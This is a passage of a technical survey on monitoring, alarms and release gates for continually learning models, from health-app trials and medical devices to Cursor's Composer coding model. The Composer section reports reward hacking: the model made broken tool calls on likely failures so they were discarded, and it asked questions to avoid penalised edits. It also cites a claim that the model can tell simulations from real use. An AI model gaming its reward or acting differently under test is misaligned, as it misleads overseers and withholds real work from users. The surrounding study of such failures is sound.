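Han and colleagues also tried a method without an alarm. They averaged the forecasts of the filter and the frozen model, giving more weight to whichever had the smaller total error so far. The first version failed a test they had set in advance. With delayed feedback, a revised version had a median error within 0.3% of the frozen model's and was at most 18% worse. After a lasting real change, it kept most of the filter's advantage on four streams and limited the error on weather, where the filter alone had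 up to 323 times the frozen model's error. The average can't protect against false target values, though, because its weights are calculated from those same values.

The evidence covers one filter, three forecasting models, five fixed streams and one forecast length, usually with three repetitions. The proof about shared target values applies more widely, to any scores that are sums over overlapping stretches of independent noise.

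### Using the bet to steer learning

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) uses a betting test to guide adaptation as well as to detect change. Its method, POEM, adapts an image classifier without labels, as Tent does. Tent always lowers the entropy of the predictions, whereas POEM tries to keep it similar to what the original model produced on ordinary images.

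For each new image, POEM calculates u, the share of ordinary images with a lower entropy. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + ε(u − 0.5)

where ε, between −2 and 2, sets the direction and size of the bet and may depend only on earlier images. If fog makes the classifier less certain and u is 0.9, a bet with ε = 1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4. POEM then works out a slightly different entropy on which the same bet would have earned less, and adjusts the classifier toward it. When the images are ordinary, no bet wins consistently, so the classifier should barely change.

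Bar and colleagues call this a "no-harm" effect and illustrate it with a simple two-class problem. When the data had not changed, lowering the entropy made the classifier give every input the same answer, while matching the entropy left the decision boundary almost where it was. When they shifted the data, matching effectively restored the original accuracy. POEM should also resist the usual form of collapse, because a collapsed classifier's entropy is far below normal and the method would push it back up.

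POEM uses the same signal for learning and monitoring, which Han and colleagues warn about but don't test in their experiments. The overlap problem need not arise with separate photographs, because they share no target values, although consecutive video frames could cause a similar problem. Masking is harder to avoid because POEM's updates are designed to make the entropy look normal. Once they succeed, the wealth stops growing whether or not the answers are right. Bar and colleagues also assume that only the images change and that the relation between an image's content and its class stays the same.

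### Telling mild shifts from harmful ones

A shift in the data does not always require a response. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that uses patients' records to predict the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive, the data change, but the model has seen many such patients and their risk is easier to predict. If the patients are much older than those in the training data, or a new microbe makes children severely ill, the predictions may become dangerous.

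An ordinary betting alarm can trip in all three cases because it tests only whether the data have changed. WATCH uses two alarms to tell the three apart. One monitors only the inputs, here the patients' characteristics. The other monitors the prediction errors, and when it trips, engineers should retrain the model. This second alarm ranks new errors against a set of past cases, which adapts between alarms while the model stays fixed.

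When the input alarm detects a shift, WATCH gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose the reference set contains 80 older patients and 20 younger ones, each with a weight of 1%, and half of the new patients are young. Each younger patient's weight rises to 2.5%, and each older patient's falls to about 0.6%. WATCH then compares new errors with those expected for the new mix of patients.

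The combination of the two alarms suggests a cause:

- If only the input alarm trips, the shift is mild and the new weights have accounted for it.
- If both trip, the new inputs may be so unlike the old ones that no weighting can account for them, as with the much older patients.
- If only the error alarm trips, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as with the new microbe.

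This does more than most breakers to identify why performance fell. But corrupted outcome records could also trip only the error alarm. Prinster and colleagues have since added a necessary assumption that the theory originally lacked. They say the correction does not affect their practical claims or experiments.

Han and colleagues applied WATCH to their saved forecast errors, and it tripped in all 180 runs. In 141 of them, it tripped before the input alarm detected any shift, so an engineer using the rules above might have concluded that the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed. When Han and colleagues forced the reweighting to begin at step 250, WATCH still tripped every time.

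The main problem here is the order of the scores, which new weights can't fix. The inputs also overlap, with successive forecasts sharing 95 of their 96 past values, so the input alarm's condition fails. On three of the five streams, the new inputs looked so different from the old ones that nearly all the weight went to a single past case. Han and colleagues chose how to summarize the inputs and when to start reweighting, so a different configuration of WATCH might do better.

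## Learning systems in medicine: fallbacks and slow decline

The alarms on the forecasting streams went off whether or not learning was helping. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes simpler monitors in two health apps that recently went through clinical trials. These monitors mainly checked that data arrived and software ran.

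Oralytics encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. An electric toothbrush with sensors records each session. Twice a day, an hour before the usual brushing time, a learning algorithm decides whether to send a prompt to the person's phone. The trial had 79 participants, ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and followed each person for 70 days. MiWaves aims to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. Its algorithm also decides twice a day whether to send a prompt. Its trial took place between March and May 2024 and followed 122 participants for 30 days each.

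Both apps use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and learns from a reward. In Oralytics the reward was the quality of brushing, measured in seconds, minus a penalty when frequent prompts were likely to make later ones less effective. In MiWaves it was a score from 0 to 3 for how much the participant engaged with the app. Each algorithm estimated how much a prompt would raise the reward and converted the estimate into a probability of sending one, always between 0.2 and 0.8. Oralytics updated its model every Sunday, and MiWaves did so daily.

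A clinical trial limits what engineers may do when something breaks. The algorithm is part of the treatment under test, and the protocol specifies it in advance, so an improvised repair would change the treatment during the trial. The teams therefore had to plan their responses to faults before the trials began.

### Red, yellow and green

Trella and colleagues sort faults into three levels:

- Red faults harm participants' experience or make the data useless for research. Examples are an unreasonable number of prompts or a database that fails to save.
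- Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or from tailoring prompts to the person, for instance because sensor data are missing.
- Green faults need only a written record, so that statisticians can allow for them later. Most green entries document red and yellow faults.

Red and yellow faults both trigger an automatic email to the algorithm's developers and appear on a dashboard visible to trial staff, but red faults need immediate attention. The Oralytics team had little time to build its monitor, so staff counted prompts by hand. They did this every day and contacted the engineers if a count was too high or too low, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024). MiWaves automated the same check.

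### What happens when an update fails

Learning and prompting have separate fallbacks. If some of the data for an update were malformed or missing, Oralytics stored the affected records but did not learn from them. If a whole MiWaves update failed, the algorithm kept its last working policy (its rule for choosing prompts) and tried again at the next update.

If the algorithm could not choose prompts, the software sent each one with a probability of 0.5. Oralytics also prepared a schedule for the next 70 days every morning, which the phone saved so that it could follow the latest one if it lost contact with the server. The first day of each schedule used current data, the rest of the first two weeks used partly estimated data, and later days used a probability of 0.5.

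The apps have a safe default because an unnecessary message does little harm, whereas a badly damaged aircraft has no safe default. Random prompts also keep the data useful, since statisticians who know the probability of each prompt can still estimate its effect.

Excluding bad records was important even though few people were affected, because Oralytics used one model for all participants and one person's corrupted data could have changed everybody's prompts. However, exclusion can also introduce bias. If data go missing mostly when people are traveling or have lost interest, the algorithm learns mainly from people who are at home and still interested.

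### The faults in Oralytics

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, list seven incidents that affected the algorithm:

| Date | Fault | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Algorithm could not read its database | 1 | Prompts with probability 0.5 |
| 16–17 November 2023 | Algorithm went offline | 23 | Last schedule saved on the phone |
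| 17 November 2023 | Algorithm could not read its database | 1 | Prompts with probability 0.5 |
| 25–30 November 2023 | No data on app use | 1 | Records left out of updates |
| 15–16 December 2023 | Unusable data on app use | 1 | Records left out of updates |
| 24–25 January 2024 | Algorithm went offline | 24 | Last schedule saved on the phone |
| 21 February 2024 | Algorithm could not read its database | 5 | Prompts with probability 0.5 |

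The developers restarted the algorithm after both outages and restarted the database after each of its failures, but they had not found the cause of the database failures when they published. App data were missing in November because, as more participants joined, the algorithm sent more requests than the central server accepted, and the server began to ignore them. The two teams reduced the number of requests. In December the server's data were malformed, and its developers corrected the format.

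Staff found another fault when the dashboard showed that only a few participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm had worked properly, but the central server had not waited for all the schedules and had sent some phones blank ones. Its developers fixed this the next business day.

The most damaging fault, which the table omits, was an engineering problem that made the system save the data of 7 participants incorrectly. Trella and colleagues had to exclude these participants, nearly 9% of the trial, from their analysis. Oralytics had a red check for errors in saving data, but such a check can miss incorrect data that are saved without an error message.

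### The faults in MiWaves

On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some participants they had identified as fraudulent, but nobody updated the algorithm's list of participants, so some people got prompts meant for others. The developers corrected the error within a day and added a check. They classed the error as yellow, although it affected what participants received.

Another fault appeared when participants traveled to a different time zone and missed a scheduled check-in. The server skipped that decision and sent the algorithm empty or duplicate data. This affected fewer than 3% of decisions, so the team left it alone during the trial and excluded the records. But the skipped decision also made the algorithm lose track of the time of day for those participants, both for that decision and for all later ones. The developers fixed this second problem within two business days. *Reproducible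 workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers gave the corrected program a new version number so that analysts could tell which version had made each decision.

The worst faults came from a lack of computer memory. The server malfunctioned twice, and the algorithm and its database crashed. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the server software and the algorithm ran on the same machine, and nothing stopped one from using up the other's memory. The team added memory and a red alert for high memory use, which went off once more before the trial ended. One crash interrupted a daily update. Because the program had not marked the update as complete, it restarted with its earlier parameters and updated successfully the next day.

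Engineers can investigate such faults only if they keep the data as the algorithm received them. In HeartSteps, an earlier app that encouraged physical activity, step counts sometimes arrived late and the algorithm based its decisions on estimates instead. The real counts later overwrote the estimates, so researchers could not reconstruct why the algorithm had made those decisions.

### An alarm that never tripped

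MiWaves also had a red alert for any participant who received prompts at more than 80% or fewer than 20% of the week's 14 decisions, meaning at least 12 prompts or at most 2. Trella and colleagues report that neither trial detected an unreasonable number of prompts.

This is surprising for MiWaves. If every prompt had a probability of 0.5, chance alone would put a participant outside these limits in about 1.3% of weeks, or about six times among 122 participants over four weeks. Probabilities closer to 0.2 or 0.8 would produce more cases, and a participant who stayed at 0.8 would exceed the upper limit in 45% of weeks. The alert may therefore have been less sensitive than described. A team can check for this before a trial by feeding the monitor artificial data that should trigger it.

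### What these monitors leave undetected

Most of the checks concerned data and software, and none measured whether participants were getting better. If the prompts had irritated people and made them brush less, the data would still have arrived on time, the probabilities would have stayed within limits, and every check could have passed. The algorithm might have corrected itself if brushing got worse soon after each prompt. Gradual fatigue with the app would have been harder to correct, because the algorithm's reward accounted for it only through an approximate penalty.

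Another problem with MiWaves was that engagement was a proxy. Its designers assumed that people who used the app more would use less cannabis. If they were wrong, the algorithm could have become better at raising engagement without helping anyone, much like a recommender that learns from clicks on misleading headlines.

Neither trial had a group without the app. Because the prompts were partly random, researchers can estimate a prompt's short-term effect, but participants who improved might have done so anyway.

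Trella and colleagues argue that researchers can validate an algorithm of this kind only after the trial has ended. For Oralytics, they tested whether the algorithm had really learned in which situations prompts help. They built a simulation from the data of the 72 remaining participants. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in that situation, then compared the results with what the algorithm had learned in the real trial.

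The algorithm correctly learned that prompts help in the evening for people who had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It also correctly learned that prompts don't help in the morning for people who brushed for about 100 seconds and had used the app. For poor brushers who had already received several prompts, its estimate of the effect of morning prompts rose steadily during the trial. The simulations without any effect produced similar rises, so what would have looked like successful learning to anyone watching the trial may have been chance.

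### LS4L2: checking the probabilities

LowSalt4Life 2 (LS4L2) is a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. The app may send a notification when participants arrive at a grocery store or restaurant. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with a learning algorithm that updates only twice for each person, two and four months after they join. Participants visit only two to four stores or restaurants a week, so more frequent updates would have little new data to use and would take more computing time.

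For failure monitoring, the team checked that each update ran on schedule and produced sensible output. Analysts also fitted the same model on their own computers and compared the results. This revealed a fault in data collection caused by software updates. The team fixed it within days and recorded it as a departure from the protocol.

The team used statistical monitoring to check whether the app sent notifications as often as it should have under the probabilities set by the algorithm. They grouped decisions by probability, in steps of 0.05, and calculated how often a notification was sent in each group. Among decisions with a probability of about 0.7, for instance, about 70% should have led to one. The difference was statistically significant in three groups, which the team considered acceptable. With at most 20 groups and a 95% interval for each, chance would produce about one such difference,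 so three is only weak evidence of a fault.

This check can find faults that the monitoring software in the other two trials might miss, such as a server that silently drops notifications, but it doesn't show whether the notifications helped. The algorithm's reward was whether the participant opened the app within 30 minutes, and Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that this may become a poor proxy late in the trial. People who have learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need the app, and the algorithm would treat their success as a lack of response.

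LS4L2 has better comparison groups. Some participants get the app without these notifications. Others keep the original rule, which sends a notification with 80% probability and serves as a frozen copy while the algorithm learns for the rest. The trial's main measure is salt intake, so a comparison at the end could show whether the algorithm raised app use without improving diets.

### Bio-creep

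Software faults often appear within days, but a device can also get worse through a series of updates that each pass their test. The advertising gate that compared each snapshot only with its predecessor had this weakness. If each update to a medical device may lower its accuracy by up to 0.5 percentage points, twenty updates could take it from 90% to 80%. Requiring every update to stay within 0.5 points of the original version limits the total loss to 0.5 points, provided the tests are accurate.

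Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) study this problem, which they call "bio-creep", in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The term comes from drug trials, where regulators may approve a new drug that is not much worse than an existing one, and the new drug may then become the standard for judging the next one.

Bio-creep can occur even with a strict rule, because every test has a limited number of cases and sometimes passes an update it should reject. Suppose a manufacturer proposes 100 updates, each 0.5 points less accurate than the version in use, and the test wrongly passes 5% of them. If the test compares each update with the version before it, about five will pass and accuracy will fall by about 2.5 points.

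Comparing every update with the original version makes repeated mistakes less likely. After one bad update has passed, a second would be one percentage point worse than the original. If the test has 4,000 labeled cases and the second update disagrees with the original on 10% of them, its chance of passing falls from 5% to about 0.4%.

Feng, Emerson and Simon compared several approval policies in simulations. Bio-creep regularly occurred under simple policies with no guaranteed limit on errors. Two policies that limited the error rate over the whole series of updates kept bio-creep under control and still approved most updates that were real improvements.

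This approach requires a lot of data. In the example above, a manufacturer would need about 25,000 labeled cases to have an 80% chance of showing that an equally good update is within 0.5 points of the original, or about 1,500 cases if the allowance were 2 points. A manufacturer with a small test set must therefore either accept a larger possible loss or reject many good updates.

A fixed reference also doesn't protect later improvements. If updates raise accuracy from 90% to 95%, a rule tied to the original would let it fall back to 89.5%. The manufacturer could raise the reference after a clear improvement. But if the improved version scored well partly by luck, its successors would have to match a score above its true accuracy.

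### A reference for changing patients

The guarantees become weaker when the patient population changes. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), earlier methods for controlling bio-creep are guaranteed to work only if the data distribution stays the same throughout. The paper looks for policies that limit errors when the distribution shifts, and it allows for past data to influence later updates.

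A change in the patient population can make an update look worse or better than it is. Suppose a hospital starts to admit older patients whose illnesses are harder to diagnose, and accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. A test that compares a new update with the original version's earlier 90% will reject even an update that handles these patients well. The manufacturer should instead run the original version on the same recent patients. If the original scores 82% and the update 84%, the update is an improvement.

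But a frozen copy can't be the only standard, because it can become useless. If the original later falls to 70%, an update that scores 69.8% would pass, although neither version may be good enough to use. The manufacturer therefore also needs to set a minimum performance level below which the device stops making recommendations, however the two versions compare.

### When treatment prevents the predicted event

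All these tests assume that somebody eventually learns whether each prediction was right. But in a hospital, clinicians who act on a good prediction can prevent the outcome it predicted. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. When the estimated risk is high, clinicians are more likely to give antibiotics, which may prevent the shock.

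Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of going into shock without extra treatment, and the model predicts this correctly. Clinicians treat 80 of them, and the treatment prevents three-quarters of the cases that would otherwise occur in this group. On average, 8 of the treated patients and 8 of the 20 untreated ones go into shock. The hospital records 16 cases instead of the predicted 40, so the model appears to overestimate the risk.

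A breaker that compared predictions with outcomes would halt a model that was working well. Retraining the model on these records would be worse, because it would then predict a risk of 16% for similar patients. If clinicians then treated only 20 out of 100, there would be 34 cases. The next retraining would raise the prediction again, so the model could swing between high and low estimates, harming patients.

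The simplest remedy is to monitor only untreated patients. In the example, 8 of the 20 go into shock, which matches the predicted 40%. But untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks, so if the model became inaccurate only for high-risk patients, the overall error rate among the untreated would hardly change.

Feng and colleagues therefore compare patients with the same predicted risk. For each level of risk, their monitor checks how often untreated patients have the event and whether this has changed since monitoring began. The comparison is valid under either of two conditions:

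- Among patients with the same predicted risk, the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have had the event without treatment. Clinicians may also use other information, as long as the monitor accounts for it.
- The choice does create a bias, but the bias stays the same over time.

The second condition covers the common situation in which clinicians first treat the patients who look sicker than others with the same predicted risk. If that risk is 40%, perhaps only 30% of the untreated patients have the event. A monitor that looks for changes can still work, because this 10-point gap between predicted and observed risk was there from the beginning. If a new team of doctors chose patients differently, the gap would change and could set off a false alarm.

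### An alarm that competes with retraining

The alarm is a cumulative sum, like the one for labeled images, but it accounts for the changing mix of untreated patients. As patients arrive, the monitor simulates their outcomes assuming the model's accuracy has not changed, and uses these simulations to set the threshold. This limits the chance of a false alarm, but only over a planned number of patients.

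Feng and colleagues, who describe monitoring and updating as a competition, tested the alarm in simulations with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%. When the model kept retraining, the alarm often came much later after a small change, because retraining quickly restored accurate predictions, but retraining was too slow to delay the alarm by much after a large change.

This is useful for a breaker. A decline that learning soon repairs causes less disturbance than one that persists, so the monitor partly indicates which declines would correct themselves. But the recorded outcomes must be trustworthy, because retraining on false records could hide the fault, as it did with the forecasting filter.

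The alarm generally took longer when clinicians trusted the model more. In these simulations the model deteriorated most for high-risk patients, and clinicians with high trust treated nearly all of them. To observe 100 untreated patients, the monitor needs a group of 200 if clinicians treat half of them, and 2,000 if they treat 95%. An alternative method, which gives more weight to the kinds of patients who seldom go untreated, never detected the change when trust was high, even though it had the true treatment probabilities.

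### A test on records from the pandemic

Feng and colleagues also applied the method to 2,434 surgical records from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, which doctors can often prevent with medication. They then froze the model and simulated monitoring from mid-December 2019, allowing a 20% false-alarm rate.

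The alarm tripped in late 2020. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and COVID-19 infection may have affected patients' health. The alarm can't distinguish between these causes. The records don't show when the model began to deteriorate, so the detection delay is unknown.

When the researchers let the model retrain continually and began monitoring in October 2020, no alarm tripped, and the model's ROC-AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. They present this as evidence that monitoring can make continued learning reliable.

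The comparison supports only part of that claim. The two models were monitored over different periods, and monitoring of the retrained one began after most of the pandemic's first year had passed. Its ROC-AUC of 0.59 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The monitor checks calibration, meaning whether events occur as often as predicted, and a model of little use can pass this check, as it can pass the prediction-bias check on click models. A hospital would need a separate check on how well the model distinguishes patients who will have the event from those who won't.

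### Planned updates under US rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, long expected their algorithms to stay fixed after approval. In 2019 it proposed approving some updates in advance. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* explains that a manufacturer would describe the types of changes it planned and how it would keep the device safe and effective after making them.

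Congress put this idea into law in 2022 under the name "predetermined change control plan", and the FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each. The law also lets the FDA require notification if a device does not work as intended under its plan.

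Testing before release can't catch a fault that appears only in use, so a manufacturer also needs to monitor the system in hospitals and keep an earlier version that it can restore. When it tests updates, it needs to compare each one with a fixed reference. Otherwise, even under an authorized plan, performance could decline gradually through a series of updates that each seem acceptable compared with the one before, a problem called bio-creep.

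## Coding assistants and agents: testing each update before it takes effect

A manufacturer with an authorized plan may update a medical device a few times a year, while Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, can release a new version of its model every five hours. Nobody can review each update by hand at that pace, so Cursor relies largely on automated tests to determine which versions reach users.

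### Learning from users' reactions

Cursor's model, Composer, reads and edits a programmer's files, runs commands and answers questions. Developers of coding models mostly use reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor explain that they train Composer on real use because the person who reads and reacts to the model's work is harder to simulate than a computer.

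Each training cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text or code) from users' sessions with the current version.
2. It turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts all the model's parameters according to those rewards.
4. It runs the new version on several test suites, including its own CursorBench, and looks for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

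The cycle is short so that the reactions concern the version in training, or one very close to it. Older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

Cursor ran A/B tests of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users, and measured a 2.28% rise in how often the assistant's edits stayed in the code. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, published without sample sizes or margins of error. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor has since released Composer 2, in March 2026, and Composer 2.5.

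### Broken tool calls

Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file. Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts could never earn a negative reward.

A discarded example has no effect on the parameters, so training never made broken calls less likely. Training did use failed attempts with valid calls, which made valid calls on similar tasks less likely and broken calls relatively more likely.

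Discarding examples can also mislead a monitor. Suppose Composer succeeds on 90% of 80 easy tasks and 30% of 20 hard ones, for a total of 78 successes in 100 tasks. If it then makes a broken tool call on every hard task, only the 80 easy tasks remain in the data. The recorded success rate rises from 78% to 90%, although users now get 72 successes instead of 78. A breaker on the success rate would not trip, but a count of discarded examples would rise from 0 to 20.

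Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, this would lower the recorded success rate to 72%, the true figure.

### Questions instead of edits

A less obvious problem arose because part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. Composer couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky.

An invented example shows how this affects the usual measures. Of 100 requests, 70 are safe and 30 are risky. Users keep 90% of safe edits and 40% of risky ones. An edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, and a question scores 0. For simplicity, no question leads to a later edit.

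| Measure | Model edits every time | Model asks about risky requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per request | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Share of edits that users keep | 75% | 90% |
| Share of requests that lead to an edit | 100% | 70% |
| Useful edits per 100 requests | 75 | 63 |

A breaker set to trip on falling reward would have missed this decline, because the harmful behavior kept the reward up. The share of edits that users keep would also have looked better. Cursor's published gains include such a measure, so readers would also need the editing rate to judge the improvement.

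In the example, the model would stop at the risky requests, because safe edits earn more than questions. A quirk in Composer's real reward kept the incentive from ever reversing. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate falls sharply if nobody intervenes, so the decline is self-reinforcing.

Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring the editing rate. The rate was informative partly because Cursor did not directly train the model to raise it. If Cursor had rewarded a high editing rate, the model could have raised it with pointless edits, making the rate much less useful as a warning.

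A lower editing rate can be fine, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. To check whether the requests really are ambiguous, engineers could run a frozen copy from a week earlier on the same requests and read the ones where the old version edits and the new one asks.

Cursor reports that it stabilized the behavior by changing the reward function, and does not report a freeze. A freeze would have stopped the decline but left users with a model that asked too many questions. Training on a corrected reward could undo that behavior.

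Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward exploits a bigger risk but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each exploit serves as a bug report. The argument is plausible for faults that annoy users immediately, but it only helps if the annoyance reaches a signal that somebody watches, and the reward did not record the edits that Composer had avoided.

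### Three designs for a gate

Cursor's tests before release are a gate, but the company gives few details about them. Three papers from 2026 describe gates more fully. *Pioneer Agent*, the automated retraining system that kept overcorrecting its spam filter, also repairs models already in use. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for an agent that checks mortgage documents at a bank. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (Ariq and Shahid, 2026) proposes a gate called CABA that limits how much a model's behavior may change.

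| Gate | What an update changes | Test cases | Condition for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pioneer Agent* | Parameters of a small language model | Known failures, and requests the old version got right | At least 96% of failures fixed (by default), at most 2 right answers lost |
| ESCROW (Shu and colleagues) | Written instructions that the agent follows | Recent cases, and a sample of cases solved earlier | Pass rate in every category at least 95% of the starting version's |
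| CABA (Ariq and Shahid) | Parameters of a model that outputs probabilities | Past inputs held back from training, without labels | No test input's output probabilities change by more than a set limit |

### A rollback over four cases

Pioneer Agent looks for patterns in a deployed model's failures, builds training examples to correct them and retrains the model. If an attempt scores lower than the one before, the agent goes back to the previous version. Each attempt starts from the base model, so restoring the earlier training data also restores the earlier behavior.

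One test used a model that sorted requests into 30 types, such as "translate" and "change language". The model misclassified 453 of 2,999 requests. After retraining, it classified 450 of those 453 correctly (99.3%) and got one wrong out of 198 that it had previously classified correctly. The system then added 17 examples aimed at the remaining genuine errors. The score fell to 98.5%, so the system rolled back the update.

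On 453 cases, 98.5% is 446 correct answers, so the fall is four cases. The evidence against the new version would be strongest if it made four new errors and fixed none. If both versions were equally good, each case on which they differed would be equally likely to favor either one, and all four would go against the new version 6% of the time. If the new version had instead fixed two old errors and made six new ones, a result at least that bad would occur by chance 14% of the time. Both probabilities are above the usual 5% threshold, so the fall does not clearly exceed sampling noise.

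The rollback was still reasonable, because the earlier version was nearly perfect on these cases and going back had almost no downside. But the paper presents it as proof that the safeguard worked, and four cases are too few to show that. The 99.3% figure is also too favorable, because the training data included corrected versions of the same failures.

Checking the 198 previously correct answers offers better protection, although the sample is small. An update that broke 1% of previously correct answers would break about two of the 198 and would stay within the limit of two regressions 68% of the time. An update that broke 3% would stay within the limit about 6% of the time.

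In seven simulated deployments, the share of harmful examples in the incoming data rose from 15% to 40%. On math problems, one model retrained by Pioneer Agent improved from 75.9% to 81.2%, while a model retrained on everything fell from 71.6% to 64.7%. Most of this difference probably comes from filtering the data. When the experimenters gave every example a correct label, the full system scored 72.2% and training on clean data alone scored 71.2%, a gap of about six cases in 572. The simulations don't measure the effect of rollback alone.

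### A floor for every category

An overall score can rise while one kind of task gets worse. Shu and colleagues' gate therefore sets a separate floor for each category:

new pass rate ≥ (1 − 0.05) × starting version's pass rate

The cases fall into three categories: routine cases, cases where the agent had invented values that were not in the documents, and special cases that the bank's policies don't explicitly cover. If the agent passed 80% of the cases in a category at the start, a new version must pass at least 76% of them.

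The reference stays fixed during a run of updates, which guards against bio-creep within that run. But the next run starts from the updated agent, so the minimum acceptable performance can still fall between runs. To prevent that, the system keeps a growing pool of solved cases. It shows some of them to the language model that rewrites the instructions, and it tests each new version on a fresh sample of others.

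A replay of four successive 15-day periods, with 210 cases each, tested whether the pool helped. It clearly preserved old fixes, as the pass rate on all cases seen so far fell from 85.7% to 70% without the pool but stayed near 84% with it. On 210 cases that the system had never used, the pass rate was 3.3 points higher with the pool, but the interval ran from −4 to +10, so the benefit for new cases remains uncertain.

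In one run, the gate rejected four of nine candidates whose overall results would otherwise have placed them among the best versions. That run used only 40 cases, about 13 per category, so the 5% tolerance amounted to less than one case. Losing a single case could get a candidate rejected, and chance may explain some of the rejections.

The gate can also miss a loss of reliability, because a case counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds on 90% of single attempts passes 99.9% of cases by this measure. If its success rate drops to 65%, it still passes 95.7%, which is above the floor of 94.9%. For a bank that runs each audit once, the error rate would rise from 10% to 35%.

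### A limit on how much behavior may change

CABA doesn't ask whether an answer is correct. It compares the probabilities that the old and new versions give to each possible output, using a measure called KL divergence:

D = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the old version's probability for an output, q is the new version's, and the sum runs over all outputs. D is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. With a limit of 0.05 on D, a 90/10 prediction between two options can shift as far as about 78/22.

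The gate calculates D for every held-out input (an "anchor") and uses the largest value, because an average could hide a drastic change on one input. It can also accept part of an update. It tries moving 5%, 10% and so on, up to 100%, of the way from the old parameters to the new ones, and takes the largest step that stays within the limit.

Ariq and Shahid prove that under two assumptions the check extends beyond the anchors:

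- Coverage: every situation that the operator wants to protect lies within a distance ρ of some anchor.
- Smoothness: D changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two situations.

The change in any protected situation is then at most

ε + Lρ

where ε is the limit used at the anchors. With ε = 0.05, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.25, which would let a 90/10 prediction shift to about 58/42. The guarantee is therefore weak when anchors are sparse or the model reacts sharply to small differences. It also covers only a single update, so Ariq and Shahid advise comparing each version with a stable reference as well.

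CABA was tested on a simple classifier that recognizes six physical activities from smartphone motion data. The experiments did not measure ρ or L, so the results show only what happened on up to 1,280 anchors, and the guarantee remains untested. Nobody has yet tried the method on a language model.

### Behavior that the tests leave out

A gate can reject an update only for faults that its test cases reveal. Suppose one in 10,000 requests is of a dangerous kind. A random sample of 1,280 cases has a 12% chance of containing at least one, and the operator would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance. Operators can add known hazards by hand, but Composer's habit of asking questions had not been a problem before. A test suite of clear, low-risk requests would have been unlikely to trigger it.

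A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that earn rewards in the simulation. He was describing training, but the same ability could make results from a simulated release test misleading.

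### Test cases wear out

Every decision to accept or refuse an update reveals a little about the test cases, even if the learning process never sees them. Engineers who keep only the updates that pass gradually select versions that suit those particular cases. Ariq and Shahid note that cases held back from training are therefore not statistically independent of later updates, and that claims about performance on new data require fresh cases or a method that accounts for reusing the old ones.

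Suppose a company tests 20 candidates on the same 500 cases, and each candidate's true accuracy is 90%. Chance would spread their scores by about 1.3 points, and the best would score about 92.5% if their errors were unrelated. In practice, related versions fail on many of the same cases, so the best score is less inflated. A company that produces a candidate every five hours has 20 in about four days.

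Optimizing an agent on the test tasks themselves can wear out a test more directly. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used several automated methods to improve an agent on difficult command-line tasks, then added new tasks. One method, GEPA, which rewrites the agent's prompt, raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. On the enlarged set, the GEPA-optimized agent scored 54.5%, slightly below the unoptimized agent's 56.8%. Its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103 and appeared to contain details of individual tasks.

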